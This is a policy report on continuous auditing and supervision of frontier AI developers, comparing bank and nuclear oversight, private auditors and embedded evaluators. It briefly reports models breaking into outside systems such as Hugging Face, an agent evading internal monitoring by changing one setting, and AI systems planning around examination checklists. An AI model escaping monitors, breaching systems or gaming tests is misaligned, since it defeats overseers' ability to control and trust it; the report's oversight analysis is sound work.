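# Continuous Regulatory Audit of AI Developers: Feasibility and Required Powers

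## What it means to audit an AI developer continuously

In an audit of an AI developer, someone independent of the company examines it against stated criteria and reaches a finding. The developer is the company that builds the AI model or product, called the "provider" in EU law and the "manufacturer" in medical device law. A continuous audit has no fixed end. The developer regularly gives the auditor information, the auditor repeats its tests, and each finding stands only until newer evidence replaces it.

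American lawmakers have begun to ask for repeated audits. Illinois passed a law in July 2026 that requires large frontier developers, the few companies building the most capable general-purpose models, to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028. A bill before the US Congress, the FRONTIER AI Act, would require an assessment every six months. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes both measures, along with voluntary or preparatory schemes in California, Connecticut and Virginia. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI, two leading frontier developers, promised independent evaluators access similar to an employee's after incidents in 2026 in which models under test broke into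 outside systems. These laws and promises leave open whether a regulator could keep auditing a developer year after year, and what powers it would need.

### Products and practices

Regulators of physical goods usually examine a product. They approve the manufacturer's design and test results, and the factory then makes copies. An audit of practices instead examines how a developer tests, secures, monitors, changes and releases its systems. For example, a product regulator might check whether the current version of a chatbot refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent. An auditor of practices would ask who decided that its refusals were good enough, and whether anybody would notice if a filter later stopped working.

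Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that a correct finding about one product can still mislead. Frontier developers run many systems at once, including research versions, previews for partners and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product, so the flagship may pass an audit while another system poses more risk. Similarly, a company may secure its public service well but guard its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) badly, and a thief who copied the weights could run the model without any of the public safeguards.

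An employee of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems for dangerous capabilities, found a fault of this kind in March 2026 during three weeks of testing how Anthropic monitors the AI agents working inside the company. Monitoring covered only traffic with a particular label, and changing a single setting removed the label, so the agent's activity bypassed the monitors. Charnock and colleagues stress that outsiders could hardly have found this without knowing Anthropic's infrastructure. Testing the public chatbot's answers would not have revealed it.

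In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) conclude that statutes should cover large AI developers instead of particular models or uses. Kalkar and colleagues want each finding to apply to a defined service, version and use, never to a developer in general, because the same model may screen job applicants in one place and draft emails in another. They disagree partly about what a finding can prove. A developer can have good practices even if a hiring tool built on its model treats applicants unfairly at a given employer, and testing that tool does not show whether the developer's weights are secure.

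Audits of practices have a weakness too, because practices can look sound on paper. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, cite the 2017 data breach at the credit agency Equifax. The company had risk registers and incident-handling policies, yet it left known vulnerabilities unpatched and attackers exploited them. An auditor of practices therefore still has to test some systems to see whether the written procedures describe what happens.

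### Why a single approval does not last

One-time approval suits products that stay the same after the regulator examines them, which AI products rarely do. A developer can retrain the model, rewrite the standing instructions that shape its answers, relax a filter, or connect the model to a new tool without changing the product's name. Brundage and colleagues call this "configuration drift" and warn that an audit's conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks. According to *The AI Evaluability Gap* (2026), evidence that would remain valid for years in traditional fields may become obsolete in months or even weeks, partly because users change their behaviour in response to the system.

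Gomez and colleagues separate three layers of an audit that go out of date at different speeds. Tests of a model's behaviour go out of date fastest, because people keep inventing new ways around its safeguards even when the developer changes nothing. Access controls, logging and monitoring change more slowly, and board oversight and the rules on who may stop a release change slowest. This is a practical reason to audit practices, since findings about them should stay valid longer than findings about a model. It also suggests that no single audit frequency suits a whole company.

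Systems that a developer uses only internally raise a further difficulty because they have no release date to which an approval could be tied. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that companies can keep retraining such systems and combining them with others, with no natural point for review. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, which explains how developers can comply with the EU AI Act, calls for reassessment of the riskiest models when their capabilities change materially, but the developer decides which changes are material.

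### From one approval to a permanent presence

Audits can be more or less continuous. The least continuous form is a one-time approval, which can catch faults before they reach the public but misses any later changes.

An annual audit comes next. Gomez and colleagues describe it as the standard interval for high-risk areas across industries, and think it fits governance and stable controls best. It shows whether a company fixed last year's faults. Its predictable date is a bigger weakness than the length of the gap between audits. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring*, simulated a firm that reports a figure in each of twelve rounds while an auditor checks every third one. A firm that knew the schedule reported honestly in the audited rounds and inflated the figure by five percentage points in the others, and the auditor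 measured no discrepancy. Choosing the rounds at random helped only when the auditor kept the choice private. The researchers wrote the firm's strategy themselves, so the simulation shows how a firm could exploit a known schedule but doesn't measure how often real companies cheat.

Auditors could make unannounced visits, as inspectors already do in food hygiene and nuclear safeguards. These visits may be hard to arrange at an AI company, because visitors to sensitive systems need vetting, supervision and managed devices.

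An event-triggered review starts after an event such as a major release, a jump in capability or a serious incident. This sends scarce auditors where the risk has just changed. However, Charnock and colleagues note that many triggers are visible only inside the company, so the auditor depends on the developer to report them, and that some triggers come only after harm. A run of small changes, each below the threshold, may never trigger a review.

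Regular reports can reveal slow trends that no single event would show. California already requires large frontier developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. But Kwon and Casper observe that the law doesn't provide the underlying test data or any independent way to verify the summaries. Meetings partly fill this gap because an official can ask an engineer why a team accepted a result, and then request the result itself.

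At this point auditing starts to become supervision, in which officials may demand information and decide what to examine and how to respond. Wills, in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, traces the approach to banking. An auditor measures a company against criteria and reports a finding, while a supervisor can also investigate an unexpected answer further, give informal advice, or delay a release. Supervisors can use audits in this work.

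Automated data feeds send logs or measurements from the developer's systems to the auditor with little or no delay. They can show within minutes that someone has switched off a filter, but they miss anything that nobody thought to measure, and the monitoring software itself needs checking. Developers can also manipulate their reports even when the auditor checks every one. Burnat and Davidson let their auditor flag a discrepancy only if it exceeds what chance could explain. For a reported rate of 50%, their rule flags gaps above about 3 percentage points when the report covers 1,000 cases, but only gaps above about 10 points when it covers 100. A firm that reports on 100 cases can therefore exaggerate by five points every time without being flagged, unless the auditor insists on a minimum sample.

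The most continuous form of audit is a permanent presence. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear plant, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, keeps examiners at institutions with more than $500 billion in assets. The AI version is an embedded assessment, in which outside evaluators get employee-like access to systems, staff and documents, usually on site. Evaluators who stay can notice things missing from reports and follow a repair until it works. Charnock and colleagues think the pace of AI development probably already justifies continuous assessments. They also acknowledge that evaluators and developers must commit staff indefinitely, that long proximity can erode evaluators' independence, and that employees may censor themselves when an evaluator is in the room.

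These forms work best together. Brundage and colleagues propose deep reviews of governance and safety culture once or twice a year, reviews triggered by training runs and releases, and automated monitoring of whatever changes daily. In practice, a continuous audit would probably use this mixture.

### A worked illustration: changes that nobody has reviewed

Suppose a developer makes significant changes to its systems at a steady rate of r per month, and an auditor reviews all of them every T months. The number of unreviewed changes is zero right after an audit and grows steadily to rT just before the next one, so the average is rT/2.

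As an illustration, suppose a developer makes one change every two months, so that r = 0.5. That is faster than the pace of major model releases, which Gomez and colleagues put at roughly one every 110 days as of December 2025, but a developer can also make significant changes between releases. The average number of unreviewed changes is 0.5 × 12 / 2 = 3 with a yearly audit and 0.75 with a quarterly one. A typical change waits six months for review with a yearly audit and six weeks with a quarterly one.

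The formula assumes that the rate is constant, that all changes matter equally, and that each audit covers everything and takes no time. If auditors instead need D months to reach a finding about the systems as they stood on the audit's first day, the average number of changes without a finding rises to r(T/2 + D). In the last column below, D is two months, about the upper end of the six to eight weeks that Gomez and colleagues give for a rapid, limited review.

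| Interval between audits | Unreviewed changes just before an audit | Average, if audits are instant | Average, if each audit takes two months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 6 | 3 | 4 |
| 6 months | 3 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 3 months | 1.5 | 0.75 | 1.75 |

When the time each audit takes is included, the quarterly schedule cuts the average by a little more than half, rather than the three quarters given by the simple formula. It also keeps auditors at work two months out of every three, which is close to a permanent presence.

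A rate of one change every two months also leaves out smaller changes. If a developer adjusted a filter or permission every day, r would be about 30, and even instant quarterly audits would leave an average of 45 changes unreviewed at any given time. Only automated monitoring could keep up with that rate, though it might miss things.

### The bodies involved and the positions in dispute

Four government bodies and several outside evaluators recur in this debate. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, in the Department of Commerce, tests frontier models and works on ways to measure their risks. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, also tests models, often before release. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including medical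 software, and once ran a pilot that assessed software companies as well as their products. METR and similar private or non-profit groups evaluate models, and lately companies, with the developers' permission.

People who agree that a single approval is not enough disagree about who should oversee developers afterwards, and how much. Some favour a permanent public supervisor whose officials follow each frontier developer closely and can intervene. Others would give the work to third-party auditors, which are private or non-profit bodies separate from both developer and government, and have the government oversee them. A third group would share oversight with the hospitals, firms and local bodies that use AI, because they see how a system behaves in their own setting. A fourth would keep oversight limited and triggered by defined events, such as a serious incident.

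Five questions divide these positions:

- Can anyone assess a company's practices repeatedly, in a way that yields consistent findings and predicts how safe its products are?
- How much access to systems, data and computing power does an auditor need?
- What does the law already allow regulators to demand, and what would require new legislation?
- How many qualified people would the work take, and who would pay them?
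- Can auditors who spend years close to a company stay independent of it?

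## The case for a permanent public supervisor

The most ambitious proposal is for government officials to supervise each frontier developer continuously, as they already do the largest banks. Conti-Brown and Werbach (2026), two professors at the Wharton School, made the case in The Wall Street Journal. *Experts Everywhere* (A Plebe's Site, 2026), a blog post that attacks the plan, quotes their core argument that banks are too complex for legislated rules alone, too important for governments to rely on market discipline, and too changeable for a one-time approval. The professors consider bank supervision the best framework for overseeing the most advanced AI companies too.

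Wills gives a fuller argument, based on a supervisor's powers to demand information and to decide how to respond. Each power depends on the other. Officials who may ask for any document have to choose which ones to request, so broad access already involves discretion. Without the power to issue orders, officials would have little leverage over a company that ignored them, even if they could read everything.

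*Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* argues that a government should use supervision only if no other kind of regulation can reach the goal, the goal matters more than the danger of giving officials so much discretion, and supervision could work. It concludes that frontier developers meet this test.

### How officials supervise a large bank

Suppose a bank takes deposits that customers can withdraw at any time and invests the money in ten-year fixed-rate bonds. If interest rates rise, the bonds lose value, and the bank may be unable to repay everyone who withdraws.

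A supervisor might first notice the problem in routine reports. Large banks send daily, weekly, monthly and quarterly figures on their business lines, risk management and internal controls, and supervisors spend most of their time reading them. They also meet regularly with people at the bank, from board members to specialists. In one of these meetings, they could ask the treasurer what convinced her that depositors would stay.

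Each year the supervisor plans which topics to examine more closely at the bank. The Systemic Risk Centre (2025) describes this planning as traditionally manual and bureaucratic, with most priorities carried over from the previous year, so a new concern about bonds may have to compete with old ones. If the supervisor selects the topic, a team of up to a dozen examiners may spend six to twelve weeks requesting documents, questioning staff and following up on the answers. Sometimes officials examine the same topic at several banks at once. They did this more after the 2008 financial crisis, because their focus on individual banks had led them to neglect risks that spread between banks.

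The examiners then give the bank their findings in private. In the US, these often take the form of a "matter requiring attention", an instruction to correct a particular weakness. Confidentiality makes banks more willing to share information they could not safely publish, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to judge the supervisor's work.

If the bank does too little, the supervisor can move from informal guidance to requiring changes, delaying a new product, and eventually imposing formal penalties. A bank that expects this has a reason to fix the fault while the matter is still private. Wills adds that companies learn that sharing information openly can earn them lighter oversight.

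Research on American banks gives the model some support. Columbia SIPA's *Supervision Matters* (2026), slides from a conference on bank regulation, summarises findings that supervisors usually identify troubled banks before they fail, that examinations make banks recognise losses sooner, and that enforcement actions restrain risk-taking. Earlier intervention lowers the cost of dealing with failed banks but tightens credit.

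Supervisors don't always prevent the trouble they identify. Tarullo (2026), in *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?*, notes that the second, third and fourth largest bank failures in US history, by nominal assets, all came in the spring of 2023. The research also covers banking, where losses eventually appear in the accounts. An examiner can compare the stated value of a loan with what the borrower will probably repay, but a weak safeguard doesn't appear in an AI developer's accounts.

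### Why risk management comes first

When it supervises a bank, the Federal Reserve concentrates on whether the bank has strong processes for identifying and managing its risks, and leaves the bank responsible for managing them. Bank supervisors don't usually begin by estimating how much a bank might lose. Examiners look at the underlying data when a question is especially important, or when they suspect that the bank's own summary is inadequate or misleading.

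Supervisors look first at how a bank makes decisions, because a large bank makes far more of them than any supervisor could recheck. A sound process also covers decisions the bank has yet to make. If officials approved every loan, the bank could blame them for the bad ones.

An AI supervisor working this way would start with how a developer decides that a model is safe enough to use or release. It would repeat the developer's tests only where a result was surprising or very important. This fits Ball and Ramakrishnan's recommendation to focus on procedures and activities as well as the properties of models.

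Supervisors who focus on process can end up focusing on paperwork, however. PwC's *Reimagining the bank examination process* (2025) criticises examiners who order banks to change default settings or rework governance frameworks even when the underlying controls work as intended. PwC sells services to banks, so it has an interest in the complaint, but the Federal Reserve has moved in the same direction. In *The Hidden Risks of Simplifying US Bank Supervision*, Seru (2026) reports that the Federal Reserve has begun cutting staff, raising the bar for enforcement and relying more on data-driven tools, and warns that these changes could make it harder to spot emerging risks. Anyone who wants to copy bank supervision therefore has to choose between the Federal Reserve's earlier approach and its newer one.

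### Resident inspectors and the value of being there

Resident inspectors at US nuclear plants are a permanent presence in a more literal sense. They can look at equipment and watch operators at work, which suits an industry where the danger comes from physical processes.

Bank examiners mostly need documents, data and explanations, all of which they can get without being based at the bank. British regulators generally manage without the resident examiners that the largest US banks have. Officials who supervise banks and nuclear plants do, however, stay assigned to one company long enough to learn its systems, habits and people. In 2014, for instance, the Federal Reserve had 15 to 20 staff assigned exclusively to each of the eight largest bank holding companies. An AI developer's important evidence is also mostly digital, so a supervisor could probably keep a dedicated team without permanently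 basing it in the developer's building.

Some evidence favours keeping supervisors close to the firms they supervise. According to Columbia SIPA, on-site examinations and proximity make supervision more informative. Part of the benefit of on-site examinations may come from more thorough investigation rather than physical presence, since supervisors call any inspection "on-site" if they actively gather private information, even remotely. The benefit of proximity is harder to explain this way.

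Some examinations should take place at the developer's offices, because copying the model weights to a government building would give thieves a second place to steal them from. A Plebe's Site objects to the whole plan partly on these grounds, citing Chinese cyber espionage against the US government and leaks by officials. Wills also lists security as a drawback. Examiners who work on the developer's machines avoid the extra copy, but they could still leak what they learn.

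### What an AI supervisor would examine

A reasonable starting rule is that the supervisor may see any evidence that the developer's own safety team relies on, or ought to rely on. Much of this would go into a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a given use. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) suggests that regulators could require one before a developer deploys a new frontier system. The table shows one way to divide up the evidence.

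| Evidence | What it could reveal | When the supervisor would want it |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessments, test results and safety cases | Why the company judged a system safe enough | Routinely, and before major releases |
| Records from internal monitoring | Whether safeguards work and whether anyone acts on alerts | Continuously, partly through automated feeds |
| Logs of model outputs and written reasoning, without customers' identities | How the model behaves in real use | In regular samples |
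| A version of the model that doesn't refuse harmful requests | What the model could do for someone who got past its safeguards | In deep examinations |
| The model's internal workings | Faults that tests of its answers missed | More often as methods for interpreting them improve |
| Training data | Whether somebody planted harmful examples | When there is a specific suspicion |

The algorithms used in training are commercially very sensitive, and a supervisor would rarely need them.

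Officials would also want to talk to staff, including the engineers who run the tests, the security team and whoever can stop a release. Wills would let supervisors observe internal meetings. Financial firms must keep business conversations on company email and phone systems, which supervisors can check later. A similar rule for AI developers would make it harder to hide a decision in private messages, although colleagues could still talk privately in person.

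This access would include systems that the public never sees. Wills points out that supervisors could learn of new capabilities before a company announces them and monitor how the company uses AI tools in its own work. A regulator that tests only released products cannot do either.

### What it could order

Wills would begin with a law that forbids certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless the developer submits to supervision. At first the supervisor might do little more than collect reports and share good safety practices among developers. If it found serious risks, it could delay a release, require changes to a system or, in extreme cases, revoke the developer's licence.

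*Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) gives an earlier list of possible powers. A regulator could demand information, investigate sites, require audits and make developers report serious accidents. It could enforce its decisions by publicly naming companies that break the rules, fining them or keeping them out of the market.

Officials might use such powers to deal with a flaw like the one the METR employee found at Anthropic, where changing one setting let an AI agent escape monitoring. They could ask for a repair by a certain date and warn other developers to look for the same fault. If the company missed the date, they could limit what the agent may do until the repair worked, and could then fine the company or suspend its licence. A third-party auditor could report the same flaw, but without legal backing it couldn't limit the agent's permissions.

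Testing powers alone would give a government body much less leverage. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) comments on a proposal to require the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to evaluate models before release. Under that proposal, the Center couldn't block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the Center missed its deadline. The requirement would therefore constrain developers less if the Center lacked the capacity to finish evaluations on time.

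A supervisor can order a company to withdraw a chatbot that runs on the company's own servers. But once a developer has published a model's weights, nobody can recall the copies, as *Who Can Say No?* (2026) observes in its discussion of product recalls. For these models, the power to delay a release is therefore worth far more than the power to order a withdrawal afterwards.

Another question is which body should hold these powers. Conti-Brown and Werbach suggest an AI risk supervisor funded by industry fees. The Senate would confirm its leaders, the president could remove them, and its expert staff would be shielded from daily political pressure. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, also want Congress to create a new expert agency. They argue that the US government keeps stretching laws written for other industries and purposes,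 and that each workaround makes the next one harder.

### How well the premises hold

The case for copying bank supervision rests on five claims about frontier developers: they would game predictable checks, their systems are complex, safety can worsen quickly, the harm could be very large, and there are only a few of them.

AI developers could plausibly game audits, but there is little direct evidence of how often they do. The simulation by Burnat and Davidson showed that a firm can exploit a known schedule, and financial firms have long done so. An official who may ask about anything is harder to prepare for than a fixed list of questions. But no team could read everything, so supervisors depend on companies to select and organise information, and a company could bury or omit an important document. Other forms of regulation share this weakness and usually offer fewer ways to follow up a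 suspicion.

An AI system may itself help to game an examination, a problem bank examiners never faced. *Who Can Say No?* warns that an AI system can read a checklist and plan around it. Unscheduled questions to staff don't solve this. The supervisor would also need tests that the model can't recognise as tests, and its examiners would have to keep inventing new ones.

The complexity of AI supports having a dedicated team, up to a point. Juneja and Sane (2026), in *Supervising what you cannot inspect*, contrast AI with the scorecards that banks have traditionally used. A scorecard was a short, fixed list of factors, and a supervisor could trace each one to a document and ask why the bank chose it. AI models change continuously, and the banks that use them often rent them from another company. A supervisor based at the developer would at least be dealing with the company that makes the changes.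 After a year, its staff might understand the developer's monitoring and release decisions well but still know little about why the model gives a particular answer, because the developer often doesn't know either. This is another reason for supervision to focus first on a company's practices.

Safety can worsen quickly, since a developer can weaken a safeguard or give an internal model new permissions on any day. That is a good argument for constant information, but not for copying bank examinations unchanged. Gomez and colleagues put major model releases roughly 110 days apart. An examination of six to twelve weeks would take up 38% to 76% of that interval, and the next model might be nearly ready when the findings arrived. An AI supervisor would need shorter examinations, or would have to reserve long ones for things that change slowly, such as who has the authority to stop a release.

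The size of the possible harm matters because dedicated supervision is expensive. A simple calculation shows how much. Let C be the yearly cost of supervision, including the cost of delaying useful products. Let L be the loss from a catastrophe, and d the amount by which supervision reduces its yearly probability. Supervision is worth its cost if

d × L > C.

If, for illustration, supervision costs $1 billion a year and a catastrophe would cause $1 trillion in losses, supervision has to reduce the yearly probability of catastrophe by more than 0.1 percentage points to justify its cost. A larger possible loss lowers that threshold. But if supervisors can't reduce the probability at all, no loss is large enough to justify them. People who argue for supervision by stressing the severity of an AI catastrophe therefore also have to show that supervisors could help prevent one.

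Wills acknowledges that many of the most serious risks are still speculative. He thinks this favours supervision, because officials can watch and learn without imposing rigid rules, and can increase their oversight if the danger becomes clearer. That is a sensible way to deal with uncertainty, provided the supervisor stays restrained in the meantime. Wills himself warns that its scope may grow and that it may use its powers too vigorously.

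A public supervisor would have few companies to oversee. The Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five frontier developers, whereas the US has 54 nuclear power plants and the Federal Reserve applies its fullest form of supervision to eight bank holding companies. The institute suggests that a government could assess so few developers itself, perhaps faster and more independently than a private assessment industry that would have to start from nothing.

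The number of frontier developers could rise, because capabilities become cheaper to reproduce over time. The government would then have to supervise more companies, or raise the threshold and leave out some whose models would have counted as frontier a few years earlier. Foreign developers are even harder to supervise. *Who Can Say No?* identifies borders as the point where the comparison with bank supervision fails. A US supervisor could closely watch every developer in California and have no power over a similar one abroad.

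### Supervising without an agreed measure of risk

Banks and nuclear plants have standard ways to express risk, but frontier AI doesn't. A bank with a one-day value at risk of $50 million at the 99% level expects to lose more than that on only one day in a hundred. Nuclear engineers estimate core damage frequency, the yearly chance of an accident that damages a reactor's core. If that chance is 1 in 10,000 for each reactor, 100 reactors would average one such accident a century. AI developers can report how often a model refuses dangerous requests or completes a hacking exercise, but there is no accepted method for turning those scores into the probability of a disaster, so critics can fairly ask what target a supervisor would hold developers to.

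Supporters reply that this uncertainty favours discretion over fixed rules. A legislature that wrote a numerical limit today would probably pick the wrong test or the wrong number, and the law might take years to change. *From Principles to Rules* proposes starting with broad duties, such as reducing risks to an acceptable level, with regulators and third parties closely overseeing compliance. Officials could change what they ask for as they learned more, without waiting for new legislation.

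Bank supervisors also work without an agreed target, though the objection implies they have one. Tarullo, a former governor of the Federal Reserve, points out that Congress never said how safe banks should be, and that supervisors exercise wide discretion as a result. But they do have agreed measures that show whether a bank has become riskier since last quarter. An AI supervisor would have to rely on rougher signs, such as how much internal AI activity the developer monitors, how many alerts remain uninvestigated, and how long repairs take. These signs describe the developer's practices, and a company could do well on all of them while its models became more dangerous.

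Discretion also has drawbacks. Tarullo argues that the lack of a standard makes bank supervisors' work hard to judge. An AI supervisor that appeared too strict or too lenient would be hard to judge for the same reason. PwC complains of "regulation through supervision", in which examiners' findings become general standards without the openness and deliberation of formal rulemaking. Wills accepts that discretion can lead to arbitrary decisions and leave companies unsure how to comply.

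An unnecessary request for documents wastes some staff time, whereas an unnecessary order to delay a release can keep a useful product from people for months. A legislature could therefore let officials ask for almost anything, but require them to give written reasons and allow a quick appeal whenever they stop a release.

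## The case for private auditors under government oversight

A permanent public supervisor needs officials who understand frontier AI well enough to question the engineers who build it. Supporters of private auditing doubt that governments can hire enough such officials in time. They therefore want governments to set the goals and independent bodies outside government to do the auditing.

The best argument for private auditors is speed. A government starting today would have to pass a law, create or enlarge an agency, and recruit from the small group of experts whom developers also want to hire. By the time its examiners understood how a company monitors its AI agents, the company might have replaced the monitoring system. Private evaluators already exist and can start as soon as a developer lets them in. The METR employee who found the gap in Anthropic's monitoring needed the company's permission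 but no new law. Evaluators can also specialise, with one group studying biological risks and another the inner workings of models. The same group can work with developers in several countries.

Publishing more information wouldn't remove the need for auditors. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that publishing some safety information could help malicious actors or reveal commercial secrets. Companies also write their own reports. Brittney Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, quotes Anthropic's chief executive admitting, of the hundreds of pages his company publishes, that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". An auditor can read the confidential material and tell the public which claims it supports.

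Officials would still have to decide how much risk the public should bear, because the auditors are unelected and have no authority to do so. Officials would also need the power to enforce the auditors' findings, since developers could otherwise ignore them.

### What the auditors would examine

Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors check whether a developer's claims about safety and security are true, and compare its systems and practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. The audits would cover four kinds of risk: misuse of a model, for instance in a cyberattack; unintended model behavior; theft of the model or its users' data; and social harms such as addiction to chatbots. Auditors would examine the developer's training processes, use of computing power and governance records, and would interview staff.

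Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" to show how far readers can rely on an audit. At the lower levels, the auditor depends heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. Level 1 matches the best current practice, and they recommend it as a baseline for frontier AI. At Level 2, their near-term goal for the most advanced developers, the auditor would use more confidential information, rely less on the company's word and examine the company's risks more broadly. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible, but at Level 4 an auditor could rule out any significant deception by the company.

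For now, even a good audit relies partly on the company's honesty. Only governments can make it an offence to lie to an auditor, and doing so would be useful immediately.

Each finding would state the conditions under which it holds and would lapse automatically when those conditions changed, for instance when an automated feed showed that the developer had replaced a filter.

Brundage and colleagues want private auditors partly to avoid relying entirely on governments for technical expertise, capacity and agility. Several co-authors work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, evaluators that would probably gain work from the plan. The Institute for Security and Technology, by contrast, thinks there are few enough developers for a government to assess them itself.

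The plan also requires public oversight through an "auditor of auditors" similar to the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the non-profit body that the US Congress created in 2002 to inspect the firms that audit listed companies. The new body could revoke a poor auditor's accreditation, and the government would have final approval over its standards. Governments would also demand audits of the AI systems they buy, and regulators would sometimes receive full reports that the public saw only in redacted form. Somebody in or near government would therefore need to recognise a superficial audit. That takes fewer people than auditing every developer, but they need much of the same knowledge.

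### Regulatory markets

Legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark would delegate more. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), they propose that governments license private regulators and require AI companies to buy regulation from one of them.

The government first sets the outcome it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars. Several private regulators then apply for licences by showing that they can achieve it. Each devises its own methods, which might include detailed rules, monitoring software or inspections, and a company chooses the regulator whose methods suit it best. The government checks the results and can withdraw the licence of any regulator that does not achieve the outcome. An auditor in Brundage and colleagues' plan reports on a developer, whereas a private regulator would also write the detailed rules the developer has to follow.

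Competition among private regulators should produce cheaper and better methods than a single agency would invent, but it also gives those regulators a reason to attract clients by being lenient. Hadfield and Clark rely on the government's checks to prevent this, so their scheme works only if the government can measure results.

Unlike car accidents, AI catastrophes will hopefully be too rare to use as a measure of how well regulators are working. Suppose private regulators oversee five developers for ten years, and that lenient regulation leaves each developer with a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in any year. If the risks are independent, the chance of a decade without a catastrophe is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. If strict regulation cuts the yearly risk to 0.1%, the chance rises to 0.999⁵⁰, or about 95%. A decade without a catastrophe is likely in both cases, so the government would learn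 little from it about which kind of regulation it had licensed.

Because disasters are rare, officials would have to judge private regulators on something that happens more often. They could count near misses, repeat a sample of the regulators' tests, or arrange for a developer to switch off a safeguard on a test system and see whether its regulator notices. If one regulator found 18 of 20 planted faults and another found 9, the government would learn more in a few months than it would from waiting a decade for disasters. But designing realistic faults takes expertise that the government is said to lack.

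The market would also be small. There are about five frontier developers, so a private regulator that lost one client might lose a fifth of all possible business.

### How an embedded assessment could work

Charnock and colleagues examine what auditors would do inside a company. They recommend that developers start hosting embedded assessments now, without waiting for a law, and describe the choices a developer and an evaluator would have to settle first.

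Assessments would first examine how the developer monitors the AI agents it uses internally, what limits it places on those agents, and whether its models are aligned, meaning they pursue the goals their developers intend. Later assessments could examine the security of model weights, or check whether a company was keeping a promise to slow development.

An assessment can have a fixed length, a flexible length or no end date. A fixed length is easiest to plan, but evaluators may find something surprising in the last week and have no time to pursue it. Charnock and colleagues prefer continuous assessment. Evaluators who stayed could follow changes and repairs over time, and would be ready for an emergency because they would already have contracts and some knowledge of the company's systems. In the summer of 2026, the non-profits METR and Redwood Research had six days on site at OpenAI to investigate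 how its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The investigators couldn't query the model involved.

Few organisations are qualified to do this work, so continuous assessment may not be possible everywhere yet. In the meantime, Charnock and colleagues suggest periodic reviews of flexible length, with follow-up visits after important events. They regard this as a temporary measure that falls short of continuous assessment.

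Assessments can happen at regular intervals, after specific events, without notice, or on a date the developer chooses, which lets it pick a quiet month. Reviews tied to a public release can come too late. Apollo Research points out in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that the Hugging Face incident arose well before the stage at which outsiders usually test a model. Charnock and colleagues want serious incidents and major changes to trigger a targeted investigation even when evaluators are permanently on site.

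The developer and the evaluators would agree in advance on access, security, independence and legal protection. Evaluators would get any further information they asked for unless the developer gave a specific reason to refuse. In return, evaluators might have to use company devices, accept supervision and wait before taking a job with a competitor.

Legal protection is harder to arrange. A US federal court ordered Capital One, a bank, to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach, and an AI evaluator's notes could end up in court the same way. Charnock and colleagues mention one possible reassurance, a clause that lets the developer withdraw before the evaluators publish. This would make companies more willing to take part, but it would also remove much of the value of the evaluations, because companies could block the worst reports and readers would see a flattering selection.

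**Publication.** The evaluator could publish nothing, a detailed report or something in between. Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed public reports at least every quarter, covering the evidence, the uncertainties and any advice the developer has not yet followed. At the recent pace of releases, that would mean about one report per major release. The developer would see each report before publication and could remove narrowly defined sensitive information, but could not remove findings just because they were unfavourable. The evaluator would tell readers whether any cuts affected the conclusions.

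A named senior employee would be accountable for responding to the evaluators' findings, and the developer would publish a plan for acting on them. Serious or unresolved problems would go to the board or another oversight body. As these assessments mature, evaluators would take the worst cases to a government body if everyone else had failed to act. It would then matter whether officials could order a repair or delay a release.

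### What the companies promised in 2026

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei called for slower progress in AI capabilities. He committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators regardless of what its competitors did, and Nolan (2026) reported that their access would be permanent. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then promised independent evaluators employee-like access too. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed only general support, according to Charnock and colleagues.

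Later that month, the heads of six companies signed an accord at the White House. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* lists the companies as Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, and says they promised internal controls, independent audits and board oversight. The White House was considering whether to turn the accord into binding regulation. As signed, it creates no legal duties, according to Kanchwala's *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*. In December, the companies agreed to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month and set January dates for control standards and board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

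Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, which studies biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture.

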